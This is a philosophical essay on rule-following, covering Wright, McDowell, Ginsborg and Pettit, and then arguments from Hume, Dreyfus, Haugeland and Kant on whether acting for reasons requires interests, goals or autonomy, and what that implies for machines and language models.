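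The mechanism alone would not satisfy the reason premise, because a calculator also contains mechanisms that respond to the structure of their inputs. The practice must therefore make the movement of thought the person's own reasoning. Miller needs custom and training to do the same, so Reiland's objection to Miller also applies here.

### Castling and calling something red

Wright (2007), in *Rule-Following without Reasons*, also concludes that rule-following cannot always be a matter of working out what a rule requires, but his argument does not assume that inferring is following a rule. He begins with castling, a chess move in which a player moves her king and a rook together. Her reasoning might go as follows:

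- Rule: if neither the king nor the rook has moved, the squares between them are empty, and no opposing piece attacks the king or those squares, one may castle.
- Premise: all of this is true now.
- Conclusion: I may castle now.

He calls this the *modus ponens* model, after the logical rule for arguments of this form. He thinks it fits every case in which people work out what a rule requires and could give their working as their reason. The model separates what the player knows about the rule from what she knows about the game. If she castles illegally, she may understand the rule but have forgotten that she moved her king ten turns ago. Wright points out that no single mistake can prove that somebody has misunderstood a rule, since we can always suppose that she misjudged the circumstances instead. Even someone continuing a series in her head can misjudge them, because she has to remember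 how far she has got.

Suppose she looks at a tomato and calls it red. To fit the model, she would need a rule of the form "If a thing is such-and-such, it is correct to call it 'red'", and a premise that the tomato is such-and-such. The only concept that can replace "such-and-such" is *red*, so she would need to have that concept already to apply the rule. Wright sees in this the picture of language that Wittgenstein found in Augustine, on which a child learns her first language as if she already had another and lacked only the local words. Wittgenstein thought that, for a wide class of concepts, having the concept consists in being able to use the word. If he was right, the child has no earlier concept of red for the rule to mention.

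This is the most contestable step, and Wright acknowledges that many philosophers of mind no longer accept Wittgenstein's view of thought and language. Someone who thinks infants have a concept of red before they speak could fill the gap with that concept. But they would then have to explain how infants apply it, since nobody can apply every concept on the basis of judgements that use other concepts. Wright suggests that such applications would be blind too, and leaves open whether they would involve following rules.

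Wright takes the word "blind" from §219 of the *Investigations*, where Wittgenstein says, "I obey the rule blindly." Wright thinks this means more than responding at once, without noticing any steps. A sighted person makes countless immediate judgements about her surroundings that nobody calls blind, and a strong chess player can move instantly and still have reasons for her move. A blind man in a strange place, by contrast, lacks information on which to base his steps. According to Wright, basic rule-following is similar in that no prior judgement about what the rule requires informs what people do. A chess player's knowledge of the castling rule enables her to castle legally, but a speaker's knowledge of the rule for "red" is just her ability to use the word. Wright also holds that all rule-following involves the basic kind. For example, a player who castles has to recognise which squares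 are empty.

Wright's argument casts doubt on the reason premise but does not settle whether it is false or just applies to fewer cases than it seems to. If people follow the rule for "red" and have no reason for applying it as they do, then following a rule does not require having it as one's reason, and the premise is false. But Wright also says that nothing really guides people in basic cases, and he remarks in passing that judgements made for no reason do not come from following rules. Taken literally, the remark implies that calling a tomato red is not following a rule. The premise would then be true, but it would apply to castling and email policies and not to much of ordinary speech. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, Wright describes basic judgements as rule-following and calls them rational, because the speaker means something by them and is willing to accept correction.

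### Where reasons give out

A person can have a reason without having a further reason behind it. Suppose a teacher orders a pupil to add 2, and the pupil writes 1002 after 1000. Asked why she wrote that number, she can say that the teacher told her to add 2. Asked why adding 2 to 1000 requires 1002 and not 1004, she may have no answer. Wittgenstein says that reasons soon give out and that one then acts without reasons. But the teacher's order is still her reason for writing 1002, even if she cannot answer the second question. In the same way, the sign is the driver's reason for stopping, even if she can offer no reason for taking a sign of that shape to mean that she should stop.

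Pettit makes a similar point about intentional action. An adult ties her shoelaces intentionally, but not *by* intentionally moving each finger in a certain way. A child who is still learning may have to attend to each finger movement. Pettit holds that following a basic rule is intentional in the same way as the adult's tying. The rule-follower tries to apply the word "red" to red things, but not by first doing something else, such as consulting a definition.

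This reply needs an account of how someone can grasp what a rule requires without either inferring it or merely reacting. McDowell (1984), in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, starts from the natural idea that learning what a word means obliges one to use it in certain ways, rather as a contract would. This idea seems to fail if understanding a rule always means interpreting it, because each interpretation would then need another and nothing would settle what the rule required. It also seems to fail if people simply make noises and feel compelled to make them, because there would then be no obligation. McDowell answers by drawing on Wittgenstein's remark in §201 that there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation. Someone brought up in the practice of using signposts sees which way a signpost points. She can give no further justification, but she can still be right or wrong.

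On McDowell's view, the pupil can write 1002 because the order requires it, even where justifications have run out. Marie McGinn sympathises with his rejection of accounts on which the community's agreement makes a step correct, but asks whether he has brought back a form of platonism, the idea that a rule already fixes all its applications, independently of how people respond to it. Wittgenstein had given reasons to distrust this idea.

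Wright considers how the same approach would work for colour. A speaker who is asked why she thinks the tomato is red will naturally mention how it looks. If a rule connects that look with the word "red", her judgement again fits the *modus ponens* model. The look can support her judgement without such a rule only if she already sees the tomato *as red*, so that her experience has conceptual content. McDowell defended this conception of experience in his later book *Mind and World* (1994). Wright thinks anyone who wants experience to supply reasons for basic judgements must adopt it, but he has doubts about it. It seems to leave out the experience of infants and animals, and it is unclear which contents experience can have. Seeing that something is a Geiger counter, for example, is presumably different from seeing that it is red. He also asks how concepts could get into experience before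 anyone judges anything, unless they somehow apply themselves.

### A sense that a step is right

Hannah Ginsborg denies that people have reasons at the basic level, but she thinks they have a sense of what is appropriate that a well-trained parrot lacks. As Reiland explains her view, someone who continues the series 2, 4, 6 is disposed both to say the next number and to take it to be correct in the light of what they have said so far. Taking the number to be correct is a primitive attitude because it does not depend on having grasped a rule, and Ginsborg denies that it provides a reason. People can have rules, meanings and reasons only because they first have this sense that a step is appropriate.

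Suppose a small girl who cannot yet add has learned to count in twos. She says "40" after "38", and when her brother says "39" she tells him he is wrong. If he asks why, she can only repeat the numbers. She does not seem to be applying the rule "add 2", since she doesn't know what adding is. But she is doing more than producing sounds, because she takes "40" to be the right thing to say after "38".

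Reiland sets out several objections to Ginsborg's account. A sceptic can ask whether the girl takes her answer to be correct or "quorrect", meaning correct until some future date and not afterwards. Ginsborg replies that the concept of correctness is special and this trick does not work on it, but Reiland thinks she needs to say more. Lauer objects that from the girl's own point of view, her answer is still a response she cannot explain or justify. Reiland's own worry is about lying. A man who sees a table may call it an artwork to deceive someone. He uses "artwork" with its usual meaning, though he has no disposition to respond to tables with that word and does not take it to be correct. Reiland concludes that Ginsborg's account fits continuing a series better than it fits speech, which people can deliberately misuse.

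Even if the objections about speech succeed, the girl who corrects her brother is still a problem for the reason premise as it stands. She has a standard and applies it to him as well as to herself. Whether this counts as having a reason depends partly on how demanding a sense of "reason" one uses. Ginsborg uses the word for something that comes later, but one could also say that the girl's reason for objecting to "39" is that it was wrong.

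### Learning to aim at a pattern

Pettit tries to explain how a standard could arise among creatures that did not yet follow rules. He calls them humanoids, gives them some human traits, and asks what would probably follow. He offers this as a thought experiment, not as a history.

At first the humanoids are like a pigeon that has learned to peck at triangular doors for food. The pigeon responds to new triangles of different sizes and colours, but it cannot think about triangularity or try to look out for it. Hunting together changes this for the humanoids, because to plan a hunt for a certain kind of animal, they have to think about the kind and not only about the individual animals in front of them. Suppose they call it a "tigroo". If two of them disagree about whether the animal in the bushes is a tigroo, they may still just walk away. Each would then have only his own inclination to go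 by, and whatever he was inclined to call a tigroo would be one, so he could never be wrong.

According to Pettit, teaching makes error possible. A teacher and a learner assume that they are aiming at the same pattern. When they disagree, they conclude that one of them has missed something, perhaps because of bad light or poor eyesight, and they can ask others to find out which one. Each now tries to get the pattern right, knowing that they may fail. Pettit counts this as following a basic rule. Miller had suggested that an earlier version of the account assumed the ability it was meant to explain, and Pettit offers this version partly in response. He sets Boghossian's regress aside, so his account explains where standards might come from but not how a general rule applies to a single case.

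Pettit also explains how people can follow rules when they aren't trying to. He compares them to a cowboy who lets his cattle go their own way. The cowboy does nothing as long as they stay on course, but if one strayed he would notice and bring it back. Pettit calls this standby control. A cook who reaches for tomatoes out of habit has the same control over her judgements. If she bites into one and it turns out to be a pepper, she will stop and look properly. Pettit adds that only someone who can also follow the rule actively can have standby control.

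### Habits

Yamada goes further and counts plain habits as cases of following rules. One of his examples is Donna, who drops her loose change into a jar whenever she gets near it. He proposes two necessary conditions for following a rule of the form "If C, do A" in the sense that can explain both success and failure:

- Some state of the person disposes her to do A, and it does so because, when the disposition came about, being in that state went together with C.
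- If she believed that C was the case, this belief would dispose her to do A.

These conditions exclude sweating in hot weather, because a bodily state that accompanies heat makes people sweat, and merely believing that it is hot does not. The conditions do not require the person to have the rule in mind in any form, or to apply one rule by means of another, so they avoid a regress.

Yamada presents the two conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and he notes that a phobia of spiders seems to meet both. He leaves open whether someone with the phobia follows a rule to feel fear when a spider is near. He also grants that departing from a habit is not usually a mistake. If Donna walks past the jar with coins in her pocket, this is unusual for her, but it is a mistake only if she had also adopted a policy of saving her change. By contrast, a local who forgets the custom of shaking hands with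 strangers may apologise. Yamada has identified something habits and customs share, but the custom involves a standard that the bare habit lacks.

### Rules of grammar that speakers cannot state

Chomsky holds that speakers follow many rules of grammar without being able to state them. In "John thinks he is clever", "he" can be John, but in "He thinks John is clever" English speakers normally take "he" to be someone else. Few could state the principle behind this. Chomsky argues that a system of rules in speakers' minds best explains such judgements, and in *Knowledge of Language* (1986) he responded to Kripke's doubts by defending the claim that speakers follow these rules. If he is right, the rules explain what speakers say without being reasons that they could give.

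One reply is that this is a different relation to a rule. If a foreigner uses "He thinks John is clever" to mean that John thinks himself clever, a speaker who hears him can tell him that he can't say it like that. Her reason for correcting him is that what he said was wrong. The linguist's principle explains why it sounds wrong to her, but she does not hold anyone to the principle as such. Pettit draws the distinction in terms of representations. A representation *in* a person may cause her to act without being a representation *for* her, that is, one she could consult and think about.

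Suppose neuroscientists discover that two sisters' brains use different but equivalent grammars, like the two that Quine imagined. The sisters may still give the same reason for rejecting a sentence. If they do, their unconscious rules are not their reasons, because the rules differ. Child's example of "cometh" is less clear-cut. Once he had worked out that the word is singular, he could recognise this as the rule he had been following, but a speaker who reads a linguist's principle about pronouns may not know whether she follows it.

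Chomsky could answer that a science of language needs rules that explain what speakers do, and doesn't need a further condition about their reasons. He may well be right, but the relation he describes is close to Boghossian's subpersonal notion, in which even a calculator follows the rule for addition. Someone who thinks this is all that following a rule involves has rejected the reason premise, and needs another way to deny that calculators follow rules.

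### A weaker reason premise

Wright's and Boghossian's arguments make it hard to maintain that people who follow a rule infer every step from it, or have a further reason for thinking that it requires each step. People can also follow a rule without being able to state it. It is easier to defend the weaker premise that someone follows a rule only if she treats it as a standard for what she does, so that she takes some steps to be right and others wrong, and would correct a step because it was wrong.

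The girl who counts in twos meets this condition, and so does Pettit's cook. Wright could accept this condition too, since he says that even basic rule-following involves a willingness to accept correction. The man with the compasses does not meet it if no opening would count for him as a mistake, and neither does Donna if she only has a habit. The colleague with the programmed brain may well think some of his emails deserve no answer, but he goes on answering them. The learner driver holds herself to the rule about stop signs, but she was not following it when her foot jerked onto the brake. The weaker premise therefore still states only a necessary condition.

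People cannot always need an inference to notice a mistake, or the regress would return when they correct themselves. The girl has to hear "39" as wrong, much as a speaker sees a tomato as red. McDowell would say that her training enables her to hear this, and Ginsborg would treat it as primitive. Boghossian's question of how a general rule can bear on a particular case without an inference remains unanswered.

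The change also affects the argument about machines, whose interest premise is about acting for reasons. If correcting a step because it was wrong is acting for a reason, then anyone who follows a rule must at least be *able* to act for reasons, and the argument holds with that small amendment. But if Ginsborg is right that the sense of a step as correct comes before reasons, the interest premise no longer connects with the rest of the argument. A defender of the argument would then have to show that only a creature with interests and goals can take a step to be right or wrong.

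## Why acting for reasons is said to need interests and goals

When the girl who counts in twos tells her brother that "39" is wrong, she is trying to get the numbers right. According to the interest premise, a creature that had no goals and cared about nothing would have no reason to say one number rather than another, and so could not follow a rule.

### What an agent sees in an act

The idea goes back at least to David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he remarks that people would never care what causes what if they were indifferent to both the causes and the effects. A woman who doesn't mind getting wet, for example, can learn that umbrellas keep off rain without gaining any reason to carry one. In his 1963 paper on reasons and causes, Davidson similarly held that a reason explains what someone did only if it shows what they saw in doing it, which might be something they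 wanted, enjoyed or thought was their duty.

One can build a case for the interest premise from these remarks:

1. If someone acts for a reason, the reason shows what she saw in the act.
2. What she sees in an act depends on what she is after or cares about.
3. So a creature that is after nothing and cares about nothing sees nothing in any act.
4. So such a creature never acts for a reason.

The first step is close to a definition of acting for a reason. Elizabeth Anscombe supports it in *Intention* (1957) with the example of someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. If he does not want it for anything, and sees nothing pleasant or useful about having it, other people will not understand what he means.

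The second step is more open to dispute. One argument for it is that two people can know the same facts and find different reasons in them. If a bakery halves its prices after five, one shopper may come back then, while another, who is rich and hates queues, does not. The obvious explanation is that they want different things.

### The clerk's bill

Suppose a shop clerk sells a drill for £68 and a set of drill bits for £57, and writes a total of £125 on the bill. The customer asks why it comes to 125. The clerk says that 8 and 7 make 15, so he wrote 5 and carried 1, and that 6, 5 and 1 make 12. If the customer asks why he carried the 1, the clerk will say that this is how you add.

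But the customer might also ask why he added the prices when he could have written down a round number. The clerk will then say that the bill must be right. His two earlier answers were about arithmetic, but this one appeals to a goal, because arithmetic does not require anybody to produce a correct bill. If she asks why the bill must be right, he may say that it is dishonest to overcharge people, or that the manager checks the till every evening.

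The goal does not have to appear in the clerk's calculation. Kauppinen (2016), in *Practical Reasoning*, discusses an older model on which it would. In Georg Henrik von Wright's example, a man reasons that he wants to make a hut habitable, that it will not be habitable unless he heats it, and that he must therefore heat it. Kauppinen objects to including the man's wants and beliefs among his premises, because people reason from what they believe, not from the fact that they believe it. On his own account, a background intention motivates the reasoning and ensures that the person takes a fact about the means as a reason to use them. The clerk can therefore think only about the figures, even though he would not be adding them if he didn't intend to get the bill right.

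We can test whether the goal matters by changing it and keeping the rule the same. Suppose the clerk fills in a bill as a prop for a school play. He still knows that 68 and 57 make 125, but this is no longer a reason to write 125, because any number will do. Or suppose he wants to cheat the customer out of £10, so he uses the rule to find the correct total and then writes 135. In both cases the rule still gives 125, but for him this does not count in favour of writing it.

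Someone might reply that the customer has asked two questions, what makes 125 the right answer and why the clerk wanted the right answer. On this view, the rule fully answers the first, and the clerk's concern for the bill explains only why he did the sum at all. The reply has some merit. After he retires, the clerk may pass the time on a bench by adding up the numbers of passing buses. Nothing depends on his answers, but if he notices that he has made 68 and 57 come to 115, he will correct himself, and the only goal he needs for this is to add correctly.

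So the example supports a version of the interest premise, but the goal may be very modest. A defender could also use it to connect the girl's sense that "39" is wrong with goals, even if Ginsborg is right that this sense comes before reasons. The defender could say that anyone who corrects a step because it was wrong is already trying to take the right one. This connects following a rule with having a goal, as long as the follower goes by the standard and does not merely notice it, like a customer in the queue who sees a mistake on someone else's bill and ignores it.

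### Having an interest, taking an interest and having a goal

A tree *has* an interest in rain but does not *take* an interest in it, because it neither cares about rain nor attends to it. A goal is an end that a creature pursues. Four examples show how something can have an interest, take an interest or pursue a goal without doing all three.

| | Can things be good or bad for it? | Does it care about what it is doing? | Does it have a goal of its own in doing it? |
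|---|---|---|---|
| A plant turning towards the light | Yes | No | Disputed |
| A thermostat switching on the heating | No | No | No, if Hacker is right |
| A bored conscript polishing his boots | Yes | No | Yes, to keep his weekend leave |
| A chess player attacking the king | Yes | Yes | Yes, to win |

Having an interest is not enough for acting for a reason. Light is good for a plant that turns towards it, and this helps to explain why such plants evolved to turn, but the plant does not treat the light as a reason to turn.

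A conscript finds it tedious to polish his boots as the regulations require. If "taking an interest" means finding something interesting, people can follow rules without it. But he does care about his leave, and he polishes the boots because the sergeant will cancel it otherwise. If he stopped caring about his leave, punishment and everything else, he might go on polishing from habit, but it would be hard to say what reason he saw for doing it.

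A chess player may care about the game itself, but if she is still playing at three in the morning before an exam, winning may do her more harm than good. People often follow rules when doing so is to their disadvantage, as when someone keeps an inconvenient promise, so a rule can be a person's reason even when following it is not in her interest. A defender of the premise that acting for reasons needs interests and goals could still say that only creatures with a welfare can have goals, but that is a further claim.

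The thermostat is the hardest case to classify. Nothing is good or bad for it, though a fault is bad for the people in the house. Hacker holds that it has only the purposes people give it. Someone else might say that it has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, because it corrects any departure from that temperature. But even a tendency that belongs to the creature itself may not be enough to give it reasons. Warren Quinn, in "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993), imagines a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. The man does not want to hear music or news, and he has nothing against silence. Quinn denies that this disposition gives him any reason to turn on a radio. Quinn may be right, since the man sees no more point in turning on radios than Anscombe's character sees in his saucer of mud. If so, a goal gives an agent reasons only if the agent regards it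 as worth pursuing.

### Which facts matter

Another argument for the premise concerns how people apply rules. The rule for addition does not settle which numbers belong on the clerk's bill. Suppose the customer has brought back one of the drill bits, a coffee stain makes it hard to tell whether the label reads 57 or 51, the drill is green, and it is raining. The clerk sees at once that the returned bit and the stain matter and that the colour and the rain do not. He could have further rules, such as deducting the price of returned goods, but he would also have to see when each one applied, and no list of rules would cover everything that might affect a bill.

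The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, argued that people manage this because they have needs. Needs give people goals, goals give them tasks, and tasks organise what they perceive, so that some things stand out before they have examined anything in detail. Dreyfus thought that a computer, unlike the clerk, would have to start by sorting through a heap of neutral facts. To work out what a knife has to do with a remark, for example, it would need to know whether the setting was domestic, medical or violent. It could recognise the setting only by applying a rule, but which rule to apply would again depend on the setting.

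Dreyfus argued that giving the computer a list of objectives in order of priority would not solve this, because a machine has to consult such a list at fixed points, whereas a person's concerns guide her all the time. The objectives must also be made specific in advance, but people often discover what they needed only when they find it. For example, a man who falls in love did not previously need that particular woman, but afterwards he thinks he had lacked her all along. Dreyfus concluded that a digital machine could not simulate needs of this kind, because it only passes through a series of determinate states.

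The psychologist N. S. Sutherland called drives such as hunger and thirst "parochial", since one can imagine complex systems that behave intelligently without them. Dreyfus answered that bodily needs, directly or indirectly, give people their sense of what they are trying to do. This is a claim about how human beings come to see what is relevant, and Dreyfus would need a further argument to show that nothing could do so in another way.

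John Haugeland (1979) similarly argued in *Understanding Natural Language* that understanding a text takes more than grammar. Readers of his sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet" know that the raincoat was wet, though the grammar also allows the bathtub. Other examples depend on a whole situation, such as his story of Khoja, which Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* retells. Khoja sees the moon in a well and tries to pull it out with a hook. The hook snags on a rock and comes loose, and he falls on his back. He then sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". He thought that readers of many texts must care who they are, because only someone who does can care about guilt, folly or self-respect.

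Neither philosopher was arguing that calculators do not follow the rules of arithmetic. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, describes formal systems, such as peg solitaire, as self-contained. Neither the weather nor a fire in the building affects which moves are legal. He also says that a chess machine follows rules in at least two senses, since it keeps to the rules of the game and uses rules of thumb to choose plausible moves. A calculator that adds 68 and 57 is in a similar position, because its designers have already settled what is relevant. The argument from relevance therefore applies much better to the clerk's bill than to the addition it involves.

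### How the predictions fared

Dreyfus concluded from his argument in 1972 that further significant progress in artificial intelligence was "extremely unlikely". In *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, an earlier chapter of the same book, he observed that computers did best with the abstract reasoning people had thought uniquely human, while pattern recognition and language use had proved intractable. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on artificial intelligence, had already objected to this kind of argument in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He wrote that reflections by philosophers such as Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty cannot settle, for example, whether a mechanical arm could move fast enough to catch a ball.

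By 2026 the prediction has failed. In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025), who is sympathetic to Haugeland, reports that language models now handle both ambiguous sentences and whole situations of the kind Haugeland described. ChatGPT readily says that it was the raincoat that was wet. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which relied on ambiguous pronouns, was designed to test common sense, and some of the researchers behind it have since conceded that language models have beaten it. Others doubt that it ever measured common sense.

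Much of Dreyfus's book criticises programs that worked through explicit facts and rules, and language models do not refute that criticism, because they learn from enormous amounts of text instead. But the last step of his argument was about digital machines in general, including those that run language models. If a machine must have human-like needs to pick out what matters in a conversation, and no digital machine can have them, then language models should not be able to do what they do.

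Haugeland's claim is harder to test because it concerns understanding as well as performance. In a later book, he predicted that no system could understand talk about people without sharing what he called their "ego involvement". *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) objects that a system might understand ego involvement without simulating the processes behind it, and might simulate ego involvement without having any. Lemelin gives up the prediction, accepting that language models meet Haugeland's tests for ambiguity and context, but still holds that they do not understand what they write unless they care about who they are. Other philosophers and researchers disagree about whether such models understand language at all, and Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes five positions.

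A defender can no longer argue that machines lack interests *because* they cannot tell what is relevant. Suppose a language model reads the clerk's notes and correctly allows for the returned drill bit and the stained label. Then either something matters to the model, which counts against the machine premise, or a system can pick out relevant facts when nothing matters to it, which removes the support that Dreyfus's argument gave to the interest premise.

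*Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, by Durt, Froese and Fuchs, relates the human-like text that these models produce to patterns in how people use language. A defender of the interest premise could reply that a model's sense of relevance comes from the people who wrote the original texts, to whom things mattered. That may well be true, but then a system can apply a rule to new circumstances by drawing on what mattered to other people, whereas the premise is about the interests of whoever follows the rule.

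The defender can also reply that a system which gets everything right still has no reasons if it does not care. This may be correct, but the defender would need evidence other than the system's performance. Larry Hauser, in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, warns against using a criterion for machines that nobody applies to people. The clerk's employer believes that the clerk cares about the bills because of how he deals with returned goods and stained labels. If the same conduct is no evidence of caring in a machine, the defender has to explain why rather than assume that machines are different.

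### Acting on principle

Kant's distinction between two kinds of interest helps narrow what the premise could mean. In a footnote to the *Groundwork* (4:413), he says that a human will can take an interest in something without acting *from* interest. Someone acts from interest when she wants what the action will bring about and uses reason only to work out how to get it. She takes an interest in the action itself when she acts because a principle of reason requires it.

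Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price because it is good for business. A clerk who gets his bills right because the manager checks the till also acts from interest. Another clerk, who gets them right because honesty requires it and would do so even if nobody checked, takes an interest in the action without acting from interest. Both clerks act for a reason, so the premise that acting for reasons needs interests and goals cannot require people who follow rules to want something further from doing so.

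Kant's infallibly rational being remains a problem for the premise, because in the same footnote Kant denies that a divine will has any interest. A defender could answer that even such a will has an end, since it aims at what is good, but would then be giving up the claim that it has interests, even in Kant's sense of taking an interest.

### Do reasons depend on desires?

Bernard Williams's view of reasons seems to support the premise that acting for reasons requires interests and goals. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1980), he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach a motive for doing it by sound deliberation from motives she already has. These can include loyalties and projects as well as desires. His example is Owen Wingrave, whose family urge him to join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen has no motive to join and hates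 everything about military life. Williams thought that if deliberation could not bring Owen to want to join, insisting that he had a reason to do so would be a mistake or a bluff.

Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon rejected this view. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that a person has a reason to avoid future agony even if he doesn't want to avoid it and still wouldn't after careful thought. If so, having a goal isn't necessary for having a reason. An example of Kauppinen's suggests that it isn't sufficient either. A man intends to get his uncle's money and believes that he will not get it unless he kills his uncle. It does not follow that he has a reason to kill him, since he could give up the goal instead.

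This dispute is mainly about normative reasons, which can exist without anyone acting on them, as in the case of the cyclist behind the hedge. Someone indifferent to future agony may have a reason to avoid it, as Parfit thought, but he will not act on that reason while he stays indifferent. The interest premise is about the reasons people act on, so Parfit could be right without refuting it.

A more serious problem comes from Scanlon, who argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that having a desire usually involves seeing something as a reason. Perhaps the clerk cares about the bill because he sees that overcharging is unfair, rather than finding it unfair because he already cared. Thomas Nagel had made a similar point in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). When a consideration moves someone to act, one can always say that she wanted to act on it, but this may follow from its having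 moved her and need not explain why it did.

If Scanlon and Nagel are right, whoever acts for a reason still cares about something. But nobody could then prove that a machine has no reasons by first showing that it cares about nothing, because it might come to care by recognising a reason. Williams would ask how a consideration could motivate something that had no motives to begin with. The second step of the argument for the premise depends on the answer. The question is difficult to settle in the case of people, since every adult who comes to see a new reason already cares about many things.

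### Weather Watchers and Vulcans

Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), imagines Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground that take a keen interest in the weather. They think, feel and hope for sunshine, but they cannot act and have no disposition to. Strawson uses them to argue that having a mind does not depend on behaviour. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, also separates desires from dispositions to act, and notes that one could call a Weather Watcher disposed to seek the sun because it would do so if it were able to. But a definition that broad would make the separation impossible, because everyone with a desire would count as having the disposition.

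Weather Watchers have interests but do not act, so they are not counterexamples to the interest premise. A counterexample would have to act for reasons without having interests. But Weather Watchers do show that a creature can care about something without pursuing it, so inaction does not prove that it cares about nothing. They also raise the question of whether following a rule requires behaviour. By "action" Strawson meant public behaviour, so a Weather Watcher might still count the rainy days in its head and correct itself when it loses count. If so, it follows a rule and has at least the goal of getting the count right.

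David Chalmers's Vulcans are a more direct test. In *Reality+* (2022), he describes an extreme version of the Vulcans in *Star Trek*, conscious beings who never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. They may still want to advance science or help the people around them. Suppose a Vulcan takes the clerk's job because she values fair dealing. She adds up the prices, notices that she forgot to carry a digit and corrects the total because it was wrong. She feels no satisfaction or embarrassment about how the bill turns out, but she seems to have the same reason for correcting the total as the human clerk has.

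Dreyfus could object that she would never find out what she valued, since he thought people make their needs definite by gratifying them. There is also some evidence that feeling helps people decide. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a patient with damage to the front of the brain who spent nearly half an hour listing considerations for and against two dates for his next appointment. When Damasio told him to come on the second date, he simply agreed. Damasio thought that emotion normally brings such deliberation to an end. The case suggests that people without normal emotions can have reasons but find it hard to stop weighing them.

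A critic might object that Vulcans are impossible because valuing anything requires the ability to feel. This would need an argument, and it would not be enough to say that humans learn to value things through pleasure and pain. Lynne Rudder Baker, in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argues that agents must be able to form intentions, that this requires a first-person perspective, and that machines lack one. A Vulcan could have such a perspective, so Baker's argument can distinguish Vulcans from machines without mentioning interests.

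The premise is most plausible if it requires only a goal that the agent regards as worth pursuing, even one as small as getting a sum right. The agent then doesn't need a welfare, the capacity for pleasure and suffering, or the bodily needs Dreyfus appeals to. The Vulcan, the honest clerk and the bored conscript all meet this condition, but Quinn's man with the radios does not. However, this reading makes the machine premise harder to defend. It is easy to believe that a calculator has no welfare or feelings, but the defender now has to show that no machine executing a program can regard anything as worth getting right. A defender who would rather rest her case on welfare, perhaps because she thinks that only a living thing with needs can value anything, has to argue for that connection separately.

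## Autonomy: choosing, breaking and adopting rules

The bored conscript polishes his boots for the sake of his weekend leave. That goal is his own, even though the army wrote the regulations and the sergeant decides when he polishes. The interest premise requires goals like this, and one way to explain "of its own" is to say that whoever follows a rule must be autonomous. But "autonomy" can mean being able to act or refrain, adopting a rule as one's own standard, or being free from control by others. The conscript could leave his boots dirty and accept the punishment, and he may hold himself to the army's standard of polish, but he has very little freedom from control. (In scholarship on Wittgenstein, the "autonomy of rules" means something else, namely that the rules of a language are not answerable to facts about the world.)

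### Being able to refrain

Alvarez (2013), in *Agency and Two-way Powers*, distinguishes one-way powers, which operate whenever the conditions are right, from two-way powers, which it is up to the agent whether to use. Hearing is a one-way power, because a woman with good hearing in a quiet room will hear the phone ring. Cooking is a two-way power, because she can have eggs, a pan and a free evening and still not cook an omelette. Alvarez follows Anthony Kenny, who held that the relevant kind of possibility combines an internal ability with an external opportunity. Peter Hacker also describes the ability to do something or refrain from it at will as a two-way power.

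A two-way power cannot be two one-way powers, one to cook and one not to. Each would operate whenever the conditions were right, so the woman would both cook and not cook. Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, tries to answer a dilemma that Kim Frost has raised. If a single description covers everything the power is a power to do, it seems to be a one-way power, but if no single description does, it is hard to see why it is one power and not two.

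Aristotle's example of a two-way power was medicine. A doctor who knows what health is also knows what its absence is, and can use this knowledge to heal or to harm. According to the *Introduction* (2026) to a collection of papers on two-way powers, Aristotle saw that the doctor's knowledge cannot determine whether she heals or harms, even when she has a patient and nothing prevents her from acting. He thought desire or choice had to determine it. A defender of the interest premise could use this to argue that if following a rule always exercises a two-way power, and only desire or choice can determine how an agent uses such a power, then nothing without desires or choices follows rules.

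However, someone following a rule does not always seem to exercise a two-way power. The girl who counts in twos can keep quiet when her brother says "39", but she cannot help hearing it as wrong. Someone adding 68 and 57 in her head can stop halfway, but she cannot decide to conclude that they make 126. Wittgenstein writes in §219 of the *Investigations*, "When I obey a rule, I do not choose," and then says that he obeys the rule blindly. A pupil told to add 2 can stop, but if she carries on adding 2, it is not up to her which number follows 1000. So she can refrain from going by the rule, but she cannot choose what it requires, which is what Wittgenstein's remark is about.

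Two-way powers are not enough for following rules either. Steward attributes them to animals, and a cat can stay on the sofa or jump down without following a rule. Alvarez and Frost have explored ways of showing that such powers are compatible with determinism, while Steward, E. J. Lowe and Thomas Pink argue that they are not. If the two are incompatible, a deterministic program has no two-way powers, but neither do people if the laws of nature determine everything they do.

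### Rules that one could break

Some philosophers hold that a person can follow a rule only if she could also break it. Christine Korsgaard, for example, wrote in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) that a rational being must be able to "disobey, resist, or fail to follow" any principle that applies to it. She was criticising how followers of Hume understand the principle that one should take the means to one's ends. Suppose a man wants his toothache cured but stays at home because he cannot face the dentist. If his end is by definition whatever he actually pursues, then his end is to avoid the dentist, and he has taken the means to it. Nothing he does could go against the principle, so it cannot guide him.

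Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, replied that this conflates two conditions, which Fix also discusses in *The Error Condition*. The *logical* condition is that a principle applies to an agent only if some kind of action would violate it. "Move your bishop diagonally" meets this condition, because moving it straight ahead would be a violation, but "move your bishop or don't" does not. The *imperatival* condition adds that the agent must be able to perform an action that would violate the principle.

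Lavin accepts the logical reading and rejects the imperatival one, for two reasons. First, Korsgaard and others want to derive the principles of action from what it is to be an agent, because being an agent partly consists in being able to follow them. But if it also consisted in being able to violate them, the nature of agency would no longer support following them over violating them. Second, Lavin thinks that someone could develop a will that reliably led only to right actions. If the imperatival reading were true, the principles would stop applying to her once she had perfectly mastered them.

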